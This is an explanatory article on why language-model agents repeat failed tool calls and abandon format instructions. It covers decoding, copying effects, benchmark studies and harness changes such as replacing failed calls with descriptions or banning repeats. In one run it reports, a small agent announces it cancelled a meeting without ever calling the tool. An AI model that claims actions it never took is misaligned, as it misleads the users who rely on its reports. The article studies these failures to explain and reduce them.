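# Why language models break instructions not to repeat actions or to keep a format, and what narrower context and structured output change

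## How an agent chooses its next action, and what counts as breaking a rule

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes an action, a program executes it, and the program adds the result to the text the model receives next. Companies use agents to edit code, search documents and handle customer requests. The people who deploy them write instructions in plain language, and agents often break two simple kinds. One is not to repeat an action, typically one that has just failed. The other is to keep to a fixed format, so that other software can read the output. Both failures start with how a model produces text, one small piece at a time.

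### From tokens to actions

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text.

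Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which here is "all". Random sampling picks each token in proportion to its probability, so it picks "all" 44% of the time. A setting called temperature divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95, so sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature nears zero.

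With greedy decoding, a model always continues the same text in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin write that practitioners avoid it with large models because the output is generic and repetitive, but Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, a study of small agents that repeat failed calls, describes it as a common choice in deployed agents. Gumaan's agents used greedy decoding, as did the main agent in *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which runs on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. Some of the best evidence on repetition therefore comes from agents that generate text without randomness, and repetition rates could differ under sampling.

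The probability of a whole action is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so researchers add logarithms instead. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72. A modest gain on each token can make an action likely even if the agent would almost never have written it before. For example, a call of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a log-probability of −12 nats, or a chance of about one in 170,000. If every token gains one nat, each token's probability rises to about 0.82, and the chance of writing the whole call rises to about one in eight. Gumaan measures repetition by comparing the log-probability of a call before it fails with that of the same call once the failure is on record.

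All of these probabilities depend on the context, which is all the text the model receives before it writes. The context usually opens with a system prompt, where the operator sets out the model's task and rules, and it also includes descriptions of the available tools. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the description of the tool that runs shell commands has a name, a line on what the tool does, and a list of arguments with their types (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which gives the tool's name and arguments in a form that software can execute.

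Bolin also describes the cycle itself. The harness, which is the program around the model, assembles the context and queries the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call. If it is a call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its output to the context, and queries the model again, perhaps hundreds of times for one request. Gumaan writes the step as

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

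where $C_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $o_t$ its result, and $\oplus$ means appending. So an instruction at the top stays where it is while the text below it grows, and a failed call stays in the context word for word, next to its error message.

Some agents write a complete plan first and return to the model only when a call fails. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared them with step-by-step agents on question answering over knowledge bases and Wikipedia, using GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash. The step-by-step agents showed no accuracy advantage and used two to three times as many tokens. After a failure, the model in both designs chooses the next action from the same record of calls and results, so planning ahead does not by itself keep the failed call out of the context.

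The basic loop does not check whether the model follows a rule. An instruction such as "Never repeat a call that failed" is a few tokens among thousands in the context, and it works only to the extent that it changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Training can make that change large, and probably has in recent models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt for its coding agent, Claude Code, when using Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It also reports that earlier Claude models sometimes needed the same instruction more than once. This is indirect evidence at best, because coding evaluations don't measure how often a model breaks a particular rule.

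### An office agent that breaks two rules

The example used from here on is an invented office agent with three tools: `search` finds files, `open` displays one, and `wait` pauses for a given number of seconds. Its system prompt contains the rules "never repeat a call that failed" and "reply only with a JSON object". JSON is a common notation that writes data as named fields inside braces. A user asks the agent to open the March invoice.

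| Step | What the agent writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `{"tool": "open", "file": "march.pdf", "page": 1}` | Error: file not found |
| 2 | `{"tool": "open", "page": 1, "file": "march.pdf"}` | Error: file not found |
| 3 | `Let me look for it. {"tool": "search", "query": "March invoice"}` | One match: inv-03.pdf |
| 4 | `{"tool": "open", "file": "inv-03.pdf", "page": 1}` | The invoice opens |

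Step 2 breaks the first rule because it repeats the same call. The fields are in a different order, but order doesn't matter in a JSON object. Step 3 breaks the second rule because it puts a sentence before the object. This harness extracts the object from the text anyway. A stricter one would have returned an error, which might have changed the rest of the run.

### Rules that depend on history and rules that do not

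Rules can require a model to produce something or prohibit it from doing so. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models three requirements, such as beginning every response with "STATUS:" and including an incident number, and five prohibitions, including bans on bullet points, the first person and the word "however". A model can follow one rule and break another in the same reply. At turn 13 of a scripted debugging session, Mistral Large 3 included the incident number in every response but used the forbidden bullet points in 63% of them. Gamage collected these replies in March and April 2026, so they don't cover later Mistral models.

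All eight of Gamage's rules are also format rules, because a program can check each one by matching strings in a single reply, without any earlier context. "Reply only with a JSON object" is a format rule too. Whether an output breaks a rule about variation depends on earlier outputs. The office agent was allowed to call for march.pdf to be opened at step 1, but not at step 2. The categories overlap, since "never repeat a call that failed" is both a prohibition and a rule about variation.

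Other rules also depend on history. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop whose service agent must confirm a customer's identity before looking up an order. The lookup itself is allowed, so the checker has to consider what came before it. It keeps a trace of every call and result so far, adds the proposed call, and tests whether the longer trace still satisfies the policy. Some policies can't be checked from the trace alone. The shop also requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, and the payment details may never have come up in the run, so the checker has to consult the shop's records.

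An operator can respond to violations by instructing the model (adding or rewording rules), changing its context (deleting, shortening or rephrasing the record of earlier steps) or restricting its output (blocking an output before it takes effect).

A format rule is easy to enforce by restricting the model's output, because the set of valid outputs is the same at every step. An engineer can write that set down once as a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields and values, and software can then block tokens that violate it as the model writes. But a fixed schema that allows the call in step 1 of the run also allows the repeat in step 2. To block the repeat, the harness has to store the failed call, update the set of permitted outputs after each step, and use some test for whether two calls count as the same.

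Changing the context also affects the two rules differently. If the operator deletes every earlier step, the agent still has the information it needs to write a JSON object, but the context no longer shows that the call failed and should not be repeated.

### Counting violations

Gumaan defines the exact repeat rate as the share of failed calls that match an earlier failed call from the same run character for character. The office agent had two failed calls and an exact repeat rate of zero. Gumaan also counts repeats after normalising, which means parsing each call and sorting its arguments. By that count, one of the two failed calls is a repeat.

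Chen and colleagues count a step as a looping action if both its normalised call and its result match those of an earlier step. Their loop rate is the share of runs with at least one such step, so a run with one repeat counts as much as a run with twenty. Successful calls are included, so an agent that reads the same unchanged file twice is looping even though it hasn't broken the office agent's rule. Detectors used in practice can require more repeats. OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, flags an agent as stuck when the same action has returned the same result four times in a row.

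Now suppose march.pdf does exist but is still uploading. The agent tries to open it and gets the error "file locked". It waits 60 seconds, sends exactly the same call and gets the same error. It waits again, and on the third attempt the invoice opens. A careful human assistant would have done much the same.

| Measure | Missing file (4 steps) | Locked file (5 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats among failed calls | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
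| Repeats after normalising | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Run contains a loop | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs that match the schema | 3 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Task success | Yes | Yes |

The sensible run has the worse exact repeat rate, and the two runs tie on normalised repeats and on loops. The sensible run also twice breaks the rule as worded, but the fault is in the wording, since the operator presumably meant "unless something may have changed". Comparing the results of repeated calls removes some false alarms. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 29.9% of the repeated calls that Qwen3-8B made before training brought back new information, so they don't count as loops. But a status check that returns "still uploading" twice counts as a loop, even if it was reasonable to check again.

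Benchmark designers have tried to define when a repeated tool call counts as a fault. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, faults an agent for repeating a successful tool call with the same parameters unless new user input or an error came in between. It allows a retry with corrected parameters after an error. *MEMTRACK* (2025), a benchmark of memory and state tracking, uses a language model to judge redundancy. This catches cases that string matching would miss, such as a call to list all tickets followed by the same call with a limit of 100. In another case *MEMTRACK* classes as redundant, a GPT-5-based agent listed its unread messages at its 11th tool call and again at its 23rd. The second call may have been redundant, but new messages can arrive between calls, and only a comparison of the two results would settle it.

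The number of format violations counted depends on the parser. In an early version of Gumaan's experiment, the prompt contained a sample dialogue with speaker labels. The models copied the label "you:" into their replies, and the parser rejected them. How often this happened varied with the harness under test, which spoiled the comparison, so Gumaan reran the study with a new prompt and a parser that strips such labels. An output can also match the schema and still be wrong, as in steps 1 and 2 of the missing-file run, which both ask for a file that is not there.

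Agents also waste calls in ways other than repetition. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 runs of Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B on GAIA, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks, and judged 68% of all calls removable. The most common wasted calls, such as aimless searches, returned nothing new and useful, and they did the least harm. Repeated calls were rarer but more often accompanied wrong answers.

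Users care about task success, which is only loosely linked to the other measures. Chen and colleagues found that, among runs in which the harness summarised the history, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of those with a loop and 12% of those without. Their comparison includes no Gemini model later than 3.6 Flash. A loop is clearly a bad sign, but about half of the looping runs finished the task, and a hard task may well cause both the loop and the failure.

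## Why an agent repeats a call that has just failed

An agent in a loop usually has a record of its earlier failures in its context. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use this record. They ran agents on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and used a script to find runs in which an agent kept repeating an invalid action. They froze the context at the third repetition, or at the sixth for a more extreme case, and had 13 models write the next step. In one snapshot, the agent is looking for an order dated April 19 and has tried three times to click element 1492, which doesn't exist. The agent's written reasoning changes each time (the order must be on page 2, then on page 1, then on page 2 again), but the click stays the same.

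Another model, o4-mini, graded the answers. It gave full marks for mentioning the repetition and trying something else, half marks for only trying something else, and none for repeating the action. The table shows the share of snapshots in which each model repeated the action again.

| Model | Repeated the action again |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5% |
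| DeepSeek-chat (incomplete) | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner (incomplete) | 21.3% |

Every model repeated the action in at least a fifth of the snapshots. Gaps of a few points mean little, since o4-mini agreed with human graders on only 76% of a 160-answer sample. Size made little difference within the Qwen2.5 family, where the model with 72 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts) did only four points better than the one with 7 billion. The test meas ​ured whether models could get out of loops that other agents had started, so it doesn't show how often they would get into one themselves. It also includes no model released after the first half of 2025.

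Otani and colleagues counted repeats in ordinary runs of a newer model, Gemini-3-Flash. Working step by step on two question-answering benchmarks, it repeated at least one call with identical arguments in 30–45% of tasks, often straight after the call had failed or returned nothing. When the same model planned its calls in advance, the share fell to 1.9% on one benchmark and 5.9% on the other. The pattern was weaker in other models. A step-by-step agent rereads its earlier calls before it writes each new one, which may make repeats more likely, or it may just have more chances to repeat a call.

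### Measuring the effect of one recorded failure

Gumaan tested the first of those explanations on small models. Take the office agent's call to open march.pdf. The model gives that exact string one probability before the attempt and another once the failure is on record. The corrective gain is the difference between the two, measured in logarithms:

$$G = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{failure}}$$

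Here $L$ is the log-probability of repeating the failed call, first without and then with the original call and its error message in the context. The gain is positive if this record of the failure made the call less likely, which is why a harness keeps the record, and negative if it made the call more likely.

Appending a failure puts two things into the context at once: the text of the call, and a statement that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan also scored the call after a neutral message, "Call recorded", in place of the error. This gives a third log-probability, $L_{\text{neutral}}$, which splits the change into two terms:

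$$\text{copying term} = L_{\text{neutral}} - L_{\text{before}}$$

$$\text{meaning term} = L_{\text{failure}} - L_{\text{neutral}}$$

Adding the two differences cancels $L_{\text{neutral}}$ and leaves $L_{\text{failure}} - L_{\text{before}}$, which is $-G$. For SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model, the neutral record raised the log-probability of the call by 21.69 nats and the error message raised it by another 2.23, so the corrective gain $G$ is −23.92.

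The neutral message might read as mild approval, which would inflate the copying term, so Gumaan also paired each call with a false report of success. On average, the call was about 0.8 nats more likely after the report of failure than after the report of success. These models made almost no use of the information that the call had failed.

The probe scores fixed strings instead of letting the models act, so every model is tested on the same mistakes. Gumaan made each string by taking a correct call and breaking it in one of eight ways, such as writing `find_contacts` for `find_contact`, or "September 19, 2026" where the tool expects 2026-09-19. The test covered six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools.

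| Model | Corrective gain (nats) | Copying term | Meaning term | Repeat probability, before and after | Greedy decoding repeats the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14, 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12, 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01, 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01, 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01, 0.25 | 0% |
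| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05, 0.48 | 27% |

(The two terms don't quite add up for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, probably because the averages cover slightly different items.)

The gain was negative for all six models, and on at least 90% of items for each model. It averaged −17.38 nats, or −1.03 nats per token, which means the record made each token about 2.8 times as likely on average. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect.

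Gumaan found almost the same figure per token in a second environment, where three of the models repaired short Python programs and received the interpreter's real error output. The meaning term had the opposite sign there, at least for SmolLM2-360M. The error output made the failed program less likely by 0.67 nats, compared with a copying term of 71 nats. In the office environment, the error messages had made the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because they named the tool and the argument again.

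The repeat probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average, but it is calculated over only four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. A real agent could write many other things, so the greedy decoding results in the last column of the table are closer to what an agent would do. Greedy decoding never produced the failed call before the failure. Afterwards it did so on 19% of items, and nearly all of those came from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B had the second-worst gain but never repeated the call, so a strongly negative gain doesn't by itself mean that an agent will loop.

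Copying also makes strings that resemble the failed call more likely, including the correct call, which often differs by a single argument. The correct call gained 4.3 nats on average, but the failed call gained 13.1 nats more.

### What changes the effect and what does not

Small models may repeat a failed call because they misread the error, in which case a clearer error should help, or because the text is there to copy, in which case only changes to the text should matter. Gumaan rewrote the record in different ways for two models, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and measured how the log-probability of repeating the call changed compared with the standard record. Negative numbers mean less repetition.

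| Change to the record | Effect (nats) |
|---|---|
| Error shortened to a category name | −0.28 (could be zero) |
| Error expanded with the tool's arguments and a hint | −0.20 (could be zero) |
| "Do not repeat" instruction added to the system prompt | +0.07 (could be zero) |
| Failure moved earlier in the record | −0.88 |
| Error message quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
| The same call fails twice | +3.33 |
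| The same call fails three times | +4.03 |
| Call replaced by a description of the failure | −16.37 |
| Call replaced by a bare "attempt 1 failed" | −18.62 |

Expanding the error to name the argument the model should have used made no measurable difference, but removing the failed call's text made a very large one. Replacing the text with a description removed 76% of the effect across all six models. A bare marker worked at least as well as the description, so the benefit doesn't depend on good wording.

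A second quoted copy of the call raised repetition by 1.31 nats in SmolLM2-135M but by only 0.10 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result for repeated failures is stronger, since both models moved by more than three nats after a second failure, though a third added less.

In another control, the record showed a different wrong call failing, and the model had never written the call being scored. The scored call's log-probability was 13.7 nats lower than with the standard record. Some copying remained, because the two wrong calls were variants of the same correct call and shared most of their text. Most of the effect therefore comes from having the scored call itself in the context, and little comes from seeing a call fail.

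### Six harnesses compared in free runs

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions on 24 tasks in the simulated office, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. The harness handled failed calls in six ways. In the table, a run ends in a loop if it uses all its steps and repeats an action.

| What happens after a failed call | Tasks solved | Exact repeats among failed calls | Runs ending in a loop |
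|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: call and error stay in the context | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Standard, plus a "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| A description replaces the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Clean restart: the harness deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Standard, plus a ban on writing the failed call again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description plus ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

(In a few places Gumaan's prose disagrees with the paper's own results table, for example in stating that the description raised task success and that the instruction increased repetition. The figures for success and repeats above follow the results table.)

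Clean restart did worst by a wide margin because deleting the failed step restores the exact context that produced it, so greedy decoding produces the same call again. Random sampling would sometimes produce a different call, so this result shouldn't be generalized to agents that sample.

The ban works during decoding, when software stops the model from completing any string that has already failed. It cut exact repeats from 31% to 8%, a clear difference even with 24 tasks, but the agent solved no more tasks than before. One run helps to explain why. The agent had converted 88 kilometres to miles and tried to save the result with `content=str(54.6806)`, which the tool rejected because it expected plain text. The agent sent the same call five times under the standard harness. Under the ban, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. These new calls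 didn't count as exact repeats of the first, but the task still failed.

The "do not repeat" instruction had nearly the opposite result. The agent solved 14 tasks instead of 10, with a 95% interval for the improvement of 4 to 33 percentage points. The effect on repetition is unclear, since the interval across matched tasks runs from 44 points fewer exact repeats to 12 points more. The agent also took fewer steps and generated 47 tokens per run instead of 67. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why. The instruction is therefore the better choice if an operator tracks only task success, although the ban does better on repeat rate.

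In 18% of its actions, this agent also wrote prose where the harness expected a call. For instance, it announced that it had cancelled a meeting without calling the tool to do so. Stopping the loops gives such an agent more steps, but it may not be able to use them well. These results are also for one very small model, and a difference of eight percentage points in its success rate is two tasks.

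### Where the copying comes from

Researchers had studied repetition in ordinary text generation well before anyone measured it in agents. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia text, fed it the same sentence over and over, and recorded the probability of each token. For example, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" in "I love oranges. I love oranges." with that of the first. A single earlier copy of the sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens.

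Further copies raised the probabilities until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. It occurred even in sentences made of random tokens, but it was stronger in sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability. Greedy decoding is especially prone to loops because it produces such sentences. By contrast, only about 0.02% of sentences in the human-written Wikipedia text repeated the one before. The agents in Gumaan's study behaved similarly to the looping models when the same call failed two or three times, even though an error message followed each copy.

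The best-known candidate for the mechanism behind this repetition is the induction head. Language models contain many attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens forward to help predict the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two heads that together complete the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. The first marks each token with the token that came before it. The second, the induction head, uses those marks to find the token that followed the previous occurrence of A, and raises that token's probability.

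Suppose the model in the office agent has just written `"file": "`. The same characters appear earlier in the context, followed by `march`, so an induction head would raise the probability of `march`, and then of `.pdf`. This simple procedure is the same whether or not an error message follows the call. That would explain why Gumaan's copying term is large while the meaning term is small.

Olsson and colleagues describe their evidence that induction heads account for most learning from context as strong and causal in small models, but correlational in large ones. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off all the induction heads in three models that were predicting patterned sequences of tokens. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance, while the one with 3 billion got much worse but stayed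 above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

Other components also contribute. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) identifies neurons that are active when a model repeats itself. In Gemma-2B they sit in some of the same layers as the induction heads, but in Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B their layers match poorly. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies patterns of internal activity linked to repetition in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Strengthening these patterns made the models repeat themselves more, and switching them off made them repeat less. A survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), describes work by Mahaut and Franzon that found two separate mechanisms sustaining repetition, only one of which copies patterns from the context.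 None of these experiments involved an agent's failed calls, so the link from induction heads to looping agents is a reasonable inference that nobody has tested directly.

A different explanation is that models repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) compares the two explanations. The best evidence for the training-data explanation comes from Li and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 on text sorted by how repetitive it was and found that more repetitive text produced a more repetitive model. The two explanations may partly overlap, because the amount of repetition in the training text also affects whether induction heads form.

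When agents repeat a call, they often keep its structure and change a detail. Self-reinforcement seems to apply to these near-repeats too. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in which CodeLlama wrote one `elif` branch after another. The branches had different conditions and contents, but the model's confidence rose with each one.

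Dong and colleagues also tested whether random sampling breaks such loops. On 512 coding problems chosen because models got stuck on them, CodeLlama-7B never reached a proper end under greedy decoding. It finished 3% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and 58% of the time at 0.8. If agents behave similarly, Gumaan's greedy runs may overstate how often an agent loops when it samples at a high temperature, but probably not by much when it samples at a low one.

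### Why a prohibition may do little

Gumaan relates the failure of the "do not repeat" instruction to earlier findings that naming something in a prompt can make a model more likely to produce it, even when the prompt forbids it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how often this happens in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rana took 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", added an instruction not to use that word, and sampled the model's answers.

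How often the model broke the rule depended on how likely the word was without it. Where the word's original probability was below 0.2, the model used it anyway in 5% of samples. Where the probability was 0.8 or more, it did so in 44%. Rana fits the relationship with the curve

$$p(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

where $P_0$ is the original probability and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Individual prompts scatter widely around this curve.

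Telling the model not to use a word raised that word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model then broke the rule, and in 13% of those where it obeyed. In most of the prompts where it broke the rule, the instruction lowered the probability, but not by enough. For words with an original probability of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the probability by 0.90 on average when the model obeyed and by only 0.19 when it didn't. Some of that gap follows from how the groups are defined, because a model that uses the word must have kept its probability high. The two groups looked similar until the last six of the model's 28 layers.

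This fits Gumaan's result only in part. Gumaan's instruction, "Do not repeat a call that has already failed", doesn't include the text of the call, so it can't have made the call more likely by naming it. Rana's main finding is more relevant. Prohibitions work less well when the forbidden output is already likely, and a failed call becomes much more likely once it is in the context. A simpler explanation is that the two models in that part of Gumaan's probe are poor at following any instruction. Rana's model, which usually followed prohibitions, is more than ten times the size of either.

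### Other tasks and larger models

Nobody appears to have published the corrective gain of a model with more than 1.7 billion parameters. The closest thing to a replication is a follow-up by the same author, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026), which scored eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on moves in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. The pooled gain was again negative, at −1.38 nats per token, and nearly all of it again came from copying. But the gain varied much more between models than before. Only four of the eight had a clearly negative gain, and one of them, Qwen3-0.6B, was more than three times as negative as any other. For Llama-3.2-1B, which had a negative gain in the simulated office, recording a failed move made that move less likely, as intended. The effect appeared only for illegal moves, and recording the failure of a legal move that lost the game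 didn't make that move more likely.

The follow-up also suggests why the sign varies. Once a failed move was on record, its log-probability depended little on its earlier value. A move that started one nat higher ended up only 0.18 nats higher. The record made unlikely moves more likely and likely moves less likely, bringing them towards a similar level. Greedy decoding had never chosen the unlikely moves before the failure, but it chose 22% of them afterwards. It still repeated 38% of the moves that a model had been about to play, even though they had become less likely.

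Gumaan describes this analysis as exploratory, but it affects how to interpret the first study. That probe used only broken calls that greedy decoding would not have produced. A working agent fails on calls it chose itself, which were already likely before they failed. For those calls, the record of the failure may well reduce repetition, but not enough to stop it.

The effect of size is uncertain even within the measured range. In the simulated office, larger SmolLM2 models had milder gains, but SmolLM2 was the only family there with more than one size. In the games, Qwen3 improved with size while Qwen2.5 got slightly worse, within a wide margin of error. Gumaan fitted a line through the six original models that reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but argued against using it because leaving out one model at a time moves the crossing point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. With results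 only from small models, we can't tell whether the copying term would keep shrinking in larger ones or whether they would start to make real use of the error message.

Larger models do repeat failed actions, as the results for Gemini-3-Flash and the models in *MIRAGE-Bench* show. But those tests count repeats without isolating a cause, and a capable model might repeat a call because it expects a different result or has run out of ideas. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, measures how rarely models repeat the same call after an error. Weaker models tended to stay stuck, while the best ones solved tasks with a few well-chosen calls. Further training on examples of tool use reduced the number of calls and raised accuracy by about 7%.

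Training may matter more than size. The developers of OLMo 2 1B released a version from each stage of training, and Gumaan ran the games probe on all of them. The negative gain was already present in the base model, which had only learned to predict text, as one would expect if copying causes it. Most of it disappeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. All the versions have the same architecture and size, so size can't explain the change.

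## When the model's earlier replies contradict the instruction

Language models pick up tasks from examples in their context, and copying a failed call is one case of this. If a prompt shows three English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence, a model will usually translate the fourth without being asked. Engineers use this on purpose and call it few-shot prompting. But an agent's context also contains its own earlier replies, and these can work as examples too. After step 3 of the missing-file run, the office agent's context held both the rule to reply only in JSON and a reply that broke it.

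### One instruction against up to fifty contrary replies

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested whether models follow an instruction or the pattern of their earlier replies when the two conflict. A user told the model to answer every question in a certain way, for example with the word "USA". The researchers then inserted 1 to 50 factual questions, each with a scripted reply, such as "EU", attributed to the model. Finally, the user asked a new question, which the model answered itself. They tested twelve script lengths, with 35 sets of questions for each combination of model, instruction and length, and used greedy decoding.

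Five of the instructions asked for a fixed output, either "USA" or a short sentence such as "The earth is round". Eight set a varied task, such as giving each question in Russian when the scripted replies gave it in French, or writing code in JavaScript when the replies used Python. The table shows how often each model followed the instruction, averaged over all twelve lengths, and the first tested length at which it did so half the time or less.

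| Model | Fixed output | Falls to half at | Varied task | Falls to half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
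| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Mean | 27% | 7 | 43% | 12 |

The mean turning points of 7 and 12 replies overstate how long the typical model keeps following the instruction. With fixed outputs, compliance was at half or below by the second contrary reply in eight of the 13 models, and the mean leaves out Llama 3.3, whose compliance never fell to half. The compliance averages also depend on the script lengths chosen. Half of the scripts had eight replies or fewer, so compliance late in a long conversation is lower than the table suggests. Llama 3.1 averaged 57% on varied tasks, but its compliance was near zero by the fiftieth reply.

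A model's general ability predicts little about its compliance. For fixed outputs, compliance had no significant correlation with scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, or on IFBench, a test of instruction following. For varied tasks, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, just short of significance with 13 models. Larger models don't always comply more, since the larger Qwen3 did worse than the smaller one on both kinds of task. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on later Claude or GPT models.

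Training affects how well models follow instructions. OLMo 3.1 32B followed varied-task instructions 4% of the time after its first stage of instruction training and 22% after direct preference optimisation. A final stage of reinforcement learning brought no further improvement. Gumaan found that the same kind of training removed most of a much smaller OLMo model's tendency towards failed moves.

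Models also kept following the instruction for longer when it agreed with what they had learned in training. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time when the instruction was to say something true or in favour of being helpful, and 6% of the time when it was to say the opposite. Training probably does little to reinforce an operator's arbitrary rule, such as a ban on bullet points.

Random sampling helps with loops but doesn't seem to help here. The six models that Camassa and Shiller also ran at a temperature of 1 averaged 34% compliance, compared with 38% under greedy decoding.

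### Short, identical replies and longer, varied ones

In varied tasks, unlike fixed outputs, the model has to engage with the question and its replies differ from one another. Camassa and Shiller separated these two factors with two further tests on three models. In one, the model had to read each question and label it "science" or "humanities", while the scripted replies all said "economics". This requires engagement but gives one-word replies. In the other, the model had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random animal while the scripted replies were about geography, or the other way round.

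| Instruction | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "USA" | 8% | 10% | 99% | 39% |
| Label the question | 20% | 17% | 93% | 43% |
| Write about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% | 57% |
| Write about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% | 69% |
| Varied tasks, average | 38% | 57% | 70% | 55% |

Labelling gave results close to those for "USA", and the random facts did at least as well as the varied tasks. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output is the main source of resistance, and that engaging with the question adds little. They suggest that one-word replies are easy for the model's copying mechanisms to repeat, though they didn't examine any model's internals to check.

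The conclusion fits Gemma-3 and GPT-5.2 well. Llama 3.3 shows the opposite pattern, with 99% compliance on the fixed word and only 51% and 73% on the random facts. Llama 3.1 also did better on fixed outputs than on varied tasks. Length could explain part of the difference, because the random-fact replies were longer than the labels and no test used replies that were long but all alike.

### Reasoning before the answer

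Some models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without this reasoning and scored only the final answer.

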